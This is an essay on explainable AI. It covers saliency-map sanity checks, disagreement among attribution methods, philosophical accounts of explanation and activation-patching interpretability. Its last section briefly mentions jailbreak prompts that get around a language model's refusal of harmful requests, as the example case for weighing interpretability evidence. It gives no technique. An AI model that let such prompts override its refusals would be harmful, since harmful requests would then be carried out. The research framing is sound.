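### Heatmaps that ignored the network

The methods discussed so far compute what their definitions specify, but some methods have a more basic fault. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) exposed it with two simple tests on saliency maps, the heatmaps that mark the pixels supposedly relevant to an image classifier's output.

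In the first test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output to the input, and compared the new heatmaps with the original. This took 17 stages in Inception v3, a large image classifier. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a heatmap that explained its learned behaviour should have changed a great deal. In the second test they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network is no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

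Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, failed because its heatmaps hardly changed however many layers the team randomised. Integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, had mixed results. The signs of their scores became unrelated to the original signs almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible after several stages of randomisation because the method multiplies the gradients by the pixel values.

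The failed heatmaps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that needs no model. Edges often coincide with the object in the picture, so a viewer who expects the network to rely on a bird, for example, sees the bird's outline in the heatmap and takes it as confirmation.

This is a failure of technique, because a heatmap that stays the same when the training is erased can't answer any question a user has about the trained network. Passing the tests proves much less than failing them, since the gradient passes and still gives X2 a score of 1.

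Whether a method fails these tests also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports new versions of the tests with several objects in each picture, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the gradient both passed, so these tests gave no reason to prefer either. Researchers still run the randomisation test on new methods, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Simple edge detectors can still match or outperform attribution methods. When Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on images of shapes that moved and rotated against correlated noise, it clearly beat the other attribution methods but did no better than two edge filters, and sometimes worse. It did beat the filters on brain scans with artificial lesions, which lack sharp edges.

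### Methods that disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when people apply several explanation methods to the same output. It reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods. The data scientists minded when methods gave different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Differences in the raw numbers did not bother them, because 24 of them considered those numbers incomparable.

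The team then compared six methods on tables, text and images. One model, a neural network, used seven facts about a criminal defendant to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring system, had rated the person high-risk. Ten of the fifteen pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the facts for some defendants. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words in the same position. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

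Methods that answer different questions can disagree and all be correct, so disagreement doesn't show that most of them are broken. In the two-feature model, X1 has a gradient of 1 and a marginal Shapley value of −2. Both numbers are correct, although their signs differ, as they did for bankruptcy. Some of Krishna and colleagues' results fit this interpretation. On tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the product of gradient and input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures how steeply the output changes, and the second also takes into account how large the feature is or how far it lies from a baseline. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the team ran the methods until the scores settled and computed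 the Shapley values for the seven-feature model exactly.

People who met such disagreements had little basis for resolving them. In a second study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations for the COMPAS model. When they saw a disagreement, they justified their choice mainly by the method's theory or how recent it was (33%) or by how well the explanation matched their intuition (32%). Krishna and colleagues also report that 12 of 14 people (86%) either used personal rules of thumb to resolve disagreements at work or had no way of resolving them, but this sample is small.

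One response to the disagreement has been to train models so that different explanation methods agree more about them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to do this without taking a position on the value of the explanations. This may spare people some confusion, but methods that agree can all fail to explain what the user wanted to know.

### What the scores can't tell a user

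Users ask how a model's output would change if one feature changed slightly, for example whether a higher credit score would help a loan applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that many attributions can't be used to answer this question.

Their results apply to methods with two properties that their inventors had advertised as strengths. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline:

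sum of the scores = f(x) − E[f(X)].

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP in its usual form and integrated gradients are complete and linear. The marginal scores above satisfy completeness because −2 + 3 equals the output of 1 minus the average output of 0.

The problem arises even in models with a single feature. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the case to explain is x = 2. One model outputs x/2. Another outputs 2x up to x = 1 and 3 − x beyond it. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 2, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. Yet a small increase in x raises the first output and lowers the second. The score depends on how the output at x = 2 differs from the output at the baseline, but the user wants to know how the output changes near x = 2.

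Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version. They imagined a user who must decide from the scores alone between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls". They judged any decision rule by its performance on the least favourable model consistent with each hypothesis. If the models can take sufficiently varied shapes, as neural networks of reasonable size can, no rule based on complete and linear scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. The same holds for deciding whether the output responds to the feature at all. This result undermines the reasoning of researchers studying clinical trials, who had inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of a treatment.

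The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show that the scores mislead people in typical cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that errors occur with significant probability for a random family of simple polynomial models, and found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. In the two-feature model, someone who knows that the baseline is 0 can divide X1's score of −2 by its value of −2 and recover the correct slope of 1. Someone who doesn't know the baseline may wrongly take the minus sign to mean that raising x1 would lower the output. The plain gradient is linear but not complete, and it can be used to answer questions about very small changes correctly.

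*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) adds a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that once users have defined their question, they can often answer it more directly by running the model many times on changed inputs. For example, a user can enter a higher credit score and see whether the output of the bank's model changes.

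## Explanation as deduction from laws

Attribution methods lose much of a model's computation by reducing it to one number per feature. A printout of the whole network preserves all of it, so anyone with the printout, the input and enough time can work out the output. On the account that opened the modern debate, to explain a result is to derive it from general laws and particular facts.

### Laws, conditions and a valid argument

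Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, begin with a thermometer that somebody plunges into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises fast. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first, and the expanding tube leaves more room inside. It rises because mercury, once warm, expands much more than glass. This explanation combines facts about the case (a glass tube partly filled with mercury, placed in hot water) with general laws about how the two materials expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. The pattern is

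conditions C1, …, Ck + laws L1, …, Lr ⇒ E,

where E is a sentence describing the event and the arrow stands for logical deduction.

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions. E must follow logically from the premises. The premises must include general laws without which the deduction would fail. The premises must be testable by experiment or observation, at least in principle. They must also be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the premises, but then an account could be a correct explanation for some years and stop being one when new evidence arrived. They found it more natural to conclude that such an account had never been correct.

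A deduction that explains an event is a prediction if someone gives it before the event. Hempel and Oppenheim inferred that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone could have used it to predict what it explains. "The car overturned because a tyre burst at high speed" is therefore incomplete, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre and the speed alone.

This account depends on telling laws apart from statements that merely happen to be true of every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Hempel's example of a school board whose members in 1964 were all bald. That fact doesn't explain why any one member was bald, whereas the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure helps explain why a particular gas expanded. Hempel never found a criterion for laws that satisfied him, and no later proposal has won general acceptance.

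The two-feature model fits the pattern easily if its formula counts as a law:

- Law: for all inputs, the model outputs x1 + x2.
- Conditions: x1 = −2 and x2 = 3.
- Conclusion: the model outputs 1.

Many scientific laws give only probabilities. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, extended the account to them. In an inductive-statistical explanation, the premises make the event highly probable rather than certain. If most people with a streptococcus infection recover after taking penicillin, and Jones took it and recovered, these facts explain his recovery. His infection and treatment would not explain it if fewer than half of such patients recovered. Philosophers still dispute whether probabilities explain anything. Woodward (2025), in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, denies that assigning a probability to an outcome can explain it.

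In the two-feature model, a user who knows only that x1 is negative can't give an inductive-statistical explanation of the output 1, because the model outputs 1 in only two of the six cases with a negative x1. A user who knows that x1 is exactly −2 gets a probability of one half, which is still not high. Knowing x2 as well makes the output certain, and the explanation becomes deductive. The probabilities come from what the user doesn't know, since the model is deterministic.

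### Why a longer explanation is still an explanation

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the phenomenon less explainable. They call this the indefeasibility thesis, and they reject the common belief that more accurate AI models are harder to explain because they are usually more complex.

Their argument about deductive explanations supposes that E follows from a law L and some conditions. If we replace L with a hundred more detailed laws that together entail it, E still follows and the premises are still lawlike and true, so this is still a deductive-nomological explanation. For example, one can explain why a steel ball rolls across a table by saying that magnets attract ferrous metals and that someone has brought a magnet close. Adding the distance, the friction and the laws of motion makes the explanation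 longer and harder to follow, but it is still deductive-nomological.

Erasmus and colleagues apply this account to a network that rates the density of breast tissue in mammograms, since dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. The network has 18 layers and was trained on 41,479 images. In a clinic, it agreed with expert assessments on four categories of density 90% of the time. To explain why it put an image in one category, Erasmus and colleagues would list every weight and connection, the network's architecture, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The classification follows from these premises. They accept that hardly anyone could understand this explanation, but they still count it as one.

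Erasmus and colleagues extend the thesis to three other accounts. For the inductive-statistical account, they propose explaining the network's accuracy by details of its training and data. Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account explains an event by the processes and interactions that led to it. A causal process is something, such as a sound wave, that can carry a mark or its own structure continuously through space and time. For a network, they cite the operations of each layer and the signals that pass between units. A mechanistic explanation would describe units and layers as parts and signalling as their activity. In each case they argue that discovering more causes or parts makes the explanation longer but no less causal or mechanistic.

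Erasmus and colleagues think a complex explanation is still an explanation but is harder to understand, and that understanding depends on the person as well as the explanation. They use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that somebody can understand better. A local interpretation covers only some of the original outputs. For example, if a network computes the absolute value of any number, one can replace |x| with x for positive inputs. Similarly, someone interested only in the cases where x2 = 3 can replace the formula of the two-feature model with x1 + 3. They think LIME and SHAP do roughly this, with an approximation added. Their terminology usefully separates whether an explanation is correct from who can follow it. It also means that a bank could give a rejected applicant a few million numbers and truthfully claim to have explained the decision.

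### Salt, spells and unused weights

The philosopher Henry Kyburg's example of hexed salt poses a well-known difficulty for the deductive account. Someone casts a spell on some salt and puts it in water, and it dissolves. The proposed explanation is that all hexed salt dissolves in water, and this salt was hexed and put in water, so it dissolved. The argument is valid, its premises are true and its conclusion depends on the general statement, but the spell made no difference. The argument about John Jones and his birth control pills has the same fault. As Valentino and Freitas put it, Hempel's conditions require an explanation to include the relevant premises but do not require it to leave out irrelevant ones.

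Erasmus and colleagues answer that adding remarks about hexed salt to a good explanation makes it worse but doesn't destroy it. They accept that an explanation would fail if it made the false claim that all and only hexed salt dissolves. But Kyburg's argument uses the true statement that all hexed salt dissolves and includes no statement about ordinary salt, so their answer doesn't address it.

Their further claim that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way is doubtful. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. The weights that carry this zero to the next layer contribute nothing to the output for that image, so changing any of them would not affect the result. The full list includes them alongside the weights that decided the classification, and the deductive account does not distinguish between the two. A radiologist who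 asks why the network classified a scan as dense would presumably want to know which weights, or better, which parts of the image, mattered.

### Can anyone write a true explanation of a network?

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argued that nobody can give a true explanation of an opaque network's decisions, because nobody has the necessary access to its inner workings. Erasmus and colleagues wrote partly against him. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies that their thesis is trivial if an explanation is whatever caused the output, described or not, since every output has a cause, and false if an explanation is a true text that somebody can produce, since nobody can produce one for a deep network.

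Erasmus and colleagues had already rejected the trivial reading because it would automatically make every network explainable, which would not satisfy people who ask for explainable AI. The dispute is therefore about whether someone can write a true text that meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions.

Páez thinks not, partly because nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers. His argument relies on identifiability. A standard deep learning textbook calls a model identifiable if a large enough training set can rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Deep networks usually fail this test, so he concludes that we can't know which of many equivalent models produced an output.

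This is his weakest argument. Identifiability concerns what data can determine, and nobody has to infer the weights of a stored network from data. Suppose a version of the two-feature model multiplies x1 + x2 by a number a and then multiplies the result by b. It gives the same outputs with a = 2 and b = 1/2 as with a = 4 and b = 1/4, so no collection of inputs and outputs could show which pair the model uses, but opening the file would. "Hidden" layers are those between the input and the output, and their weights are in the same file as the rest. The argument does apply to outsiders, such as a defendant whom a court has assessed with a company's secret software, but only because the software is secret.

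Páez also doubts that networks are regular enough for deterministic laws, since no class of inputs always leads to the correct decision. But a deterministic law can cover incorrect outputs too, because a wrong diagnosis follows from the weights and the image just as strictly as a right one. In his earlier paper, he pointed to randomness in how developers select data and train networks. That randomness affects a network's final weights, but in his reply to Erasmus and colleagues he accepts that the trained model doesn't behave randomly.

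He is right that reading the weights wouldn't show anyone how they relate to the input features, because a network is non-linear and the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. But Hempel and Oppenheim don't require the premises to be meaningful to a reader, and Erasmus and colleagues had conceded that few people would understand them.

Páez's objection about generality is much stronger. Hempel held that a statement is not a law if it amounts to a finite list of particular facts. Páez argues that a description of a trained network is such a list, because it only records that one weight is 0.3, another is −1.2, and so on. It describes one artefact built for one purpose, often with features that mean nothing outside its own data.

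Erasmus and colleagues could answer that the law is the function the network computes, as they do with the absolute value function. A table of the two-feature model's fourteen cases would not count as a law under Hempel's rule, but the formula x1 + x2 goes beyond those cases because it also gives an output for combinations that never occur, such as −2 and −3. Still, the formula holds only for this model. Hempel and Oppenheim accepted Galileo's rule for falling bodies as a law although it concerns one planet, but they could deduce it from Newton's laws and the mass and radius of the Earth. There are no known laws from which one could deduce a trained network's function in this way.

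Another possible repair is to count the weights among the conditions, where particular facts belong, and look for a law elsewhere. The statement that any network with these weights turns this input into this output is a candidate, but it is arithmetic rather than a law of nature. The laws of electronics are real laws and explain why the chip ended up in a certain state, but they apply equally to every program the chip runs. So, physics aside, the printout gives a valid deduction from true premises but does not clearly contain the kind of law the account requires.

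Some philosophers would consider this a fault in the account. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions Mendel's law of segregation, which says that each of an organism's two variants of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell. Biologists routinely use the law in explanations, even though it has exceptions. If explanations don't need strict laws, the function a network computes may be good enough. But then we need another criterion for which generalizations explain, since the one about the bald school board clearly doesn't.

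Páez's objections to the other versions are of mixed quality. He points out that Hempel meant the inductive-statistical account to explain single events, whereas Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain an accuracy rate. They also name no statistical law that connects training to accuracy. Páez argues that Salmon's account applies only by analogy, because the numbers passed between units are not physical marks. The hardware does contain real causes, but he cites Juan Durán's argument that each run of a program may use different physical elements. A causal explanation of a single run is still possible, though it might not apply to the next run, even if the input and output were the same.

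More generally, according to Mattioli and colleagues, Durán holds that scientific explanations have a precise structure aimed at giving a comprehensive understanding of the world, and that current XAI methods don't produce genuine explanations. The printout has a precise structure, but it gives almost nobody any understanding. People feel they understand many heatmaps, even though no stated rule connects the highlighted pixels to the output. Erasmus and colleagues would deny that an explanation must give understanding, while Páez would make understanding the goal and drop the word "explanation".

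### Deducing the input from the output

A deduction from laws can be valid without explaining its conclusion. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics, and this explains the shadow's length. One can just as validly deduce the flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, using the same laws and the sun's position, but the shadow doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall.

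The two-feature model has the same problem:

- Law: for all inputs, the model outputs x1 + x2.
- Conditions: the model outputs 1, and x1 = −2.
- Conclusion: x2 = 3.

If the earlier deduction of the output met Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, this one does too. Yet x2 was 3 before the model ran, so the output did not cause it to be 3. The problem would be more obvious if Y were a disease. Since this model is always right, one can deduce Y from its output, and the account would therefore allow the model's diagnosis to explain why the patient is ill.

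Erasmus and colleagues know about the problems of asymmetry and irrelevance, and they agree that James Woodward's account, which explains an event by what it depends on, may help with them. They don't adopt it because they think it includes pragmatic elements, such as asking for deeper or more satisfying explanations, which shouldn't affect whether something is explainable. But the direction of the computation isn't pragmatic, since the model calculates its output from x1 and x2 regardless of who is asking.

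A deduction guarantees that the premises are sufficient for the output, and anyone can check it. The gradient gives no such guarantee, since nobody could work out the output from the scores (1, 1) without also knowing the inputs and the formula. But the guarantee is not hard to achieve. Marginal Shapley scores are complete, so a user can deduce the output from them and the average output, but only because the method calculated the scores from the output.

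Sufficiency also doesn't distinguish the deduction of the output from the deduction of x2, but changing the numbers does. If someone enters 2 instead of 3 for x2, the output falls from 1 to 0, but if someone overwrites the output with 0 after the model has run, x2 is still 3.

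## Explanation by intervention

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward bases his theory of explanation on the idea of changing a variable and seeing what follows. On his account, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An explanation describes how Y depends on X, so people can work out what Y would have been if X had been different. An explanation is deeper the more of these what-if questions it lets people answer correctly.

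Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, quotes Woodward's full definition and adapts it to AI. To explain why a variable Y has the value y, one gives a generalization G about how Y changes with X, and states that X has the value x. This is at least a minimal explanation if

- these statements are true, or approximately so;
- according to G, Y takes the value y when an intervention sets X to x;
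- some intervention would give X another value, and G correctly describes the different value that Y would then take.

In the two-feature model, G can be "the output is x1 + x2". With x1 = −2 and x2 = 3, it gives the actual output, 1, and it correctly gives 0 if someone changes x2 to 2. The narrower rule "when x1 is −2, the output is x2 − 2" also meets the conditions, but it is shallower because it covers only changes to x2.

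An intervention on X must override X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be independent of Y's other causes. A doctor who gives a drug only to the healthiest patients isn't intervening in this sense, since those patients would recover more often anyway. Nobody has to carry out the intervention for the explanation to be correct, as long as G describes what would happen.

G can be a formula for one trained network and need not be a law of nature, as long as it still holds when someone changes the inputs. This removes Páez's strongest objection to treating a network's function as an explanation, which was that the function describes a single artefact.

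### Direction and relevance

Woodward's account handles the flagpole easily. Shortening the flagpole shortens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by holding up a board near its tip doesn't change the flagpole's height. The height therefore explains the shadow, not the other way round. In the two-feature model, x2 explains the output for the same reason.

Buijsman points out that the direction of explanation depends on which system one is explaining. If a program calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows, the length of the shadow does explain the program's output. An explanation of a model follows the order of its computation, even when that reverses the causal order in the world.

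The account also excludes the irrelevant premises that Hempel's conditions allow. The salt would still have dissolved without the spell, and John Jones would still not have become pregnant if he had stopped taking the pills. In a network, changing the weights one at a time can separate those that affected a classification from those that only multiplied a zero.

### Changing the input or changing the world

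There are two ways to change X2 in the two-feature model, and they have different effects. Suppose Y is a disease, X2 is a disturbance, and both affect a measurement, X1 = Y − X2. The table starts from the usual case, where Y = 1.

| Change | x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Someone enters 2 for x2 and leaves x1 alone | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Someone reduces the disturbance X2 to 2 in the patient | −1 | 2 | 1 |
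| Someone changes Y to −1 in the patient | −4 | 3 | −1 |

Reducing the disturbance in the patient has two effects that cancel. The model receives a smaller x2, which lowers the output by 1, but the measurement X1 rises from −2 to −1, which raises the output by 1. No change to X2 in the world would alter the output. In Woodward's terms, X2 is a direct cause of the output, because changing it alters the output when X1 stays fixed, but it is not a total cause.

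Both changes count as interventions, but they act on different variables, a number in the model's input and a property of the patient, so "X2 explains the output" is true of one and false of the other. Anyone who offers an explanation has to specify which they mean. An engineer testing the model would want to know about the number. A loan applicant is more likely to want to know what would happen if she changed her actual circumstances. If she hears that a smaller debt would have led to approval and pays off some of it, her savings will fall too, and the model may still reject her. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, note that researchers in causal inference and in XAI share the basic idea of a counterfactual but use and interpret counterfactuals differently.

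### Counterfactuals without a rule

Counterfactual explanations resemble Woodward's third condition, but they report a single changed case and leave out the generalization. Buijsman considers this a serious omission. His own definition says that a rule G explains the output of a black box b for the input x if, for some other input x′ and a chosen margin of error ε,

G(x) = b(x) ± ε, G(x′) = b(x′) ± ε, and b(x) ≠ b(x′).

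The margin has to be small compared with the difference between the two outputs. If it were half that difference or more, a rule that always gave the same answer could pass.

To show why the rule matters, Buijsman imagines a baseball that breaks a window. "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" seems to explain the event, he thinks, only because it suggests a rule, that glass breaks above a certain speed. "If the Earth had had a certain larger mass, the window would not have broken" is also true, since the ball would have dropped to the ground first, but it explains very little without the physics. A rejected applicant who learns that a higher income would have led to approval also fills in a rule, probably that more income is better. If the model is non-linear, that rule may be wrong.

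Some counterfactuals suggest no sensible rule. Buijsman cites an image classifier that labelled a dragonfly resting on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classified the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. He also reports an experiment with an imaginary system that recommended insulin doses. People who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision were no better at identifying the important factor, or at predicting the system's advice, than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw a rule identified the factor more often but were no better at predicting the advice, so the experiment only partly supports Buijsman's view. He repeats the experimenters' suggestion that each rule was too narrow because it covered a single decision.

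*Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) reaches the same conclusion, arguing that a satisfactory explanation needs both the changed cases and a causal equation that supports them.

Few popular methods meet Buijsman's standard in full. A decision tree fitted to the whole model usually does, because its branches cover alternative outcomes. LORE, which produces rules for single decisions, comes close. It might report that the model refuses loans to clerks under 26 who earn 800 and have no car, but would grant them if income were above 900. No single rule covers both cases, so the user doesn't know what happens between 800 and 900. Heatmaps fail because they mark the pixels that matter without showing how they matter. They can still lead people to a rule. One classifier used fingers to identify a fish called a tench, which led researchers to notice that the photographs nearly always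 showed somebody holding the fish.

A good explanation needs more than a rule, because the network itself is a perfectly accurate rule. A full printout of its weights therefore meets Woodward's minimal conditions. Buijsman argues that good explanations use more abstract variables. He borrows Woodward's example of a pigeon trained to peck at red things. "It pecked because the object was red" is better than "because the object was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at other shades of red. Similarly, "the image is mostly yellow" explains the banana label better than a list of yellow pixels does, assuming the classifier would react the same way to yellow elsewhere in the picture.

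An explanation can be too abstract. "The pigeon pecked because something stimulated it" is more abstract than "The pigeon pecked because it saw something red", but explains less. The stimulus could be a red object, food, a tickle on the chin or an electrical signal to the brain. Buijsman also counts an explanation as deeper if it is more accurate or applies more widely, including to more than one model. These aims can conflict, since a simple rule about yellow will get some images wrong that the full list of weights gets right.

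Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, takes a more favorable view of counterfactual methods. He considers only which inputs caused the model to produce one output rather than another, not causes in the world. A person has partial causal understanding if she correctly identifies at least one of these inputs, and full understanding if she identifies all of them without mistakes. Baron concludes that counterfactual methods can provide causal understanding but do not reliably provide full causal information. In the two-feature model, "if x2 had been 2, the output would have been 0" correctly identifies x2 as a cause but leaves out x1. A counterfactual that changes several inputs together might also include an input that made no difference, and a user could mistake that input for a cause.

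Baron and Buijsman disagree mostly about what to call an explanation. Baron accepts that, for Woodward, an explanation requires a generalization as well as a cause. He would add Woodward's framework to counterfactual methods, whereas Buijsman would replace them. Baron now leads a University of Melbourne project, *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, to develop new methods from Woodward's theory.

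### Swapping values inside a network

Researchers can also intervene on a network's internal activity. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2026) sees a growing consensus that XAI should rely less on correlations and input-output comparisons and more on causal experiments. He refers readers to Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner for an overview of these interventionist methods.

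The most common experiment is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the values of some internal units. She then runs it on a different input, the base, but overwrites those units with the recorded values and lets the computation continue. If the output changes, the units made a difference. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this an interchange intervention, which they define as fixing a variable to the value it would have taken if the network had received another input.

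Patching can test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Geiger and his co-authors use a task from psychology in which a person or animal sees two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One obvious algorithm checks each pair for a match, then compares the two results.

Here is a simplified version of their example network. The objects are a, b, c and d, each 0 or 1, and the first layer computes

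h1 = max(0, a − b), h2 = max(0, b − a), h3 = max(0, c − d), h4 = max(0, d − c).

The rest of the network computes y = |(h1 + h2) − (h3 + h4)| and answers "yes" if y is 0. The units h1 and h2 are both 0 when a and b match, and one of them is 1 when they differ. If the network follows the algorithm, these two units should together store the result of comparing the first pair.

| Run | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | y | Answer |
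|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 0, 0 and 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Source: 1, 0 and 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Base, with h1 and h2 from the source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |

In the base input only the items in the second pair differ from each other, and in the source input only those in the first pair do, so both runs give "no". Replacing h1 and h2 in the base run with their values from the source run should make the rest of the network treat both pairs as different, and the algorithm's answer is then "yes". The network also outputs "yes", which can't have come from either of the original runs.

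Tests of inputs and outputs alone could not have established this. A second algorithm, which compares a with c and b with d and then compares the results, gives the same answer in all sixteen cases. The network's hidden units are all zero for both 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, although a and c match only in the first. The hidden units therefore don't record whether a and c match, so no swap of their values could show that the network uses the second algorithm.

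Causal abstraction is the general version of this test. A researcher chooses a mapping τ from the states of the network to the states of the algorithm, and matches each intervention i on the network with an intervention ω(i) on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

τ(result of the network under i) = result of the algorithm under ω(i)

for every intervention that the mapping covers. Unlike the similar equation that Barbiero and colleagues used to define interpretability, this one requires the intermediate steps to match as well as the final results.

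Trained networks are rarely this tidy. If one unit holds p + q and another holds p − q, neither holds p, but half their sum equals p. Researchers therefore often change the coordinates of a layer before they swap anything. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the task with two pairs, no grouping of individual units matched the algorithm, but a rotation of the layer's coordinates revealed a match. Distributed alignment search finds such rotations automatically by training them until the swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts.

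### When every algorithm fits

Once researchers can train the mapping, they have to decide how complicated it may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit, that each layer keeps all the information about the input, and that each layer can still lead to every possible output. Roughly, a sufficiently complicated mapping can decode the input from a layer, do the algorithm's work itself, and write back whatever values produce the required answer. (The small network above escapes the theorem because its first layer loses information.)

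Their experiments showed that this happens in practice. They used the task with two pairs and a language task with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm for the language task checks the order of the names and then picks one. They measured how often a swap produced the answer the algorithm predicted.

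Their most complicated mappings reached more than 80% on the task with two pairs, even for networks with random weights, and 100% on the language task for untrained language models. They also fitted the algorithm to small trained models that had never learned the task. An untrained model has no method for choosing between Juana and Kristi, so the mapping must have supplied it.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, arguing that under a loose enough definition of computation, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. David Chalmers and others replied that an object must have the right causal structure to carry out a computation. The theorem suggests that even this is not enough if any mapping is allowed.

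The most common restriction is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, on the grounds that a network's later layers can easily use information stored linearly. In the language experiments, linear mappings fitted well only as the model learned the task, which is how a good test should behave. But Sutter and colleagues found that a linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned some of the task. And some networks store information non-linearly. Geiger and his co-authors cite small networks that repeat sequences of symbols, in which the direction of a vector represents the symbol and its size represents the position. They knew of no comparable case in a large language model that researchers had causally tested.

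Researchers could instead report how the fit improves as the mapping gets more complex. Sutter and colleagues think this may be necessary when there is no reason to expect the network to store information linearly, but they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. An earlier debate about probes, small models trained to predict some property from a network's internal activity, ended without agreement on the same question.

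A third restriction is to test the mapping on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the complicated mapping did badly. Geiger and his co-authors also think a good explanation should generalise, helping people predict what a system will do in new circumstances or after more training. They accept that any mapping that gives control over the network shows that the network implements the algorithm, but they don't think every such claim explains much. They cite evidence that linear mappings help to predict how a model handles variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

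Geiger and his co-authors think a pure interventionist account can't exclude the strange mappings, because these do give control. That seems right for the perfect mapping in the theorem, which covers every input. But a mapping trained in practice may give wrong answers to what-if questions about new names, which would make it a shallow explanation by Woodward's standard.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has a single true division into parts. They would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. By this standard, a network can have several good divisions, but a division that works only on the examples used to find it is not good enough.

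### What an experiment on a network can support

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often claim more than their experiments support. They use Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into observation, intervention and counterfactuals. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests, except when certain prompts, known as jailbreaks, get around the refusal.

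| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: some internal activity predicts refusal | One can detect refusal from this layer | This layer produces refusal |
| Intervention: replacing the activity changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
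| Counterfactual: a certain change would have made the model refuse one harmful request that it answered | The change would have worked for this request | The change would work for other requests |

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This is too pessimistic for claims about particular units, because a researcher can change one unit's value and rerun the network on the same prompt, keeping any randomness in word choice fixed. The difficulty is real for claims about concepts. To find out what a model would have done if it had been "more honest", a researcher must first know which internal change amounts to more honesty and nothing else.

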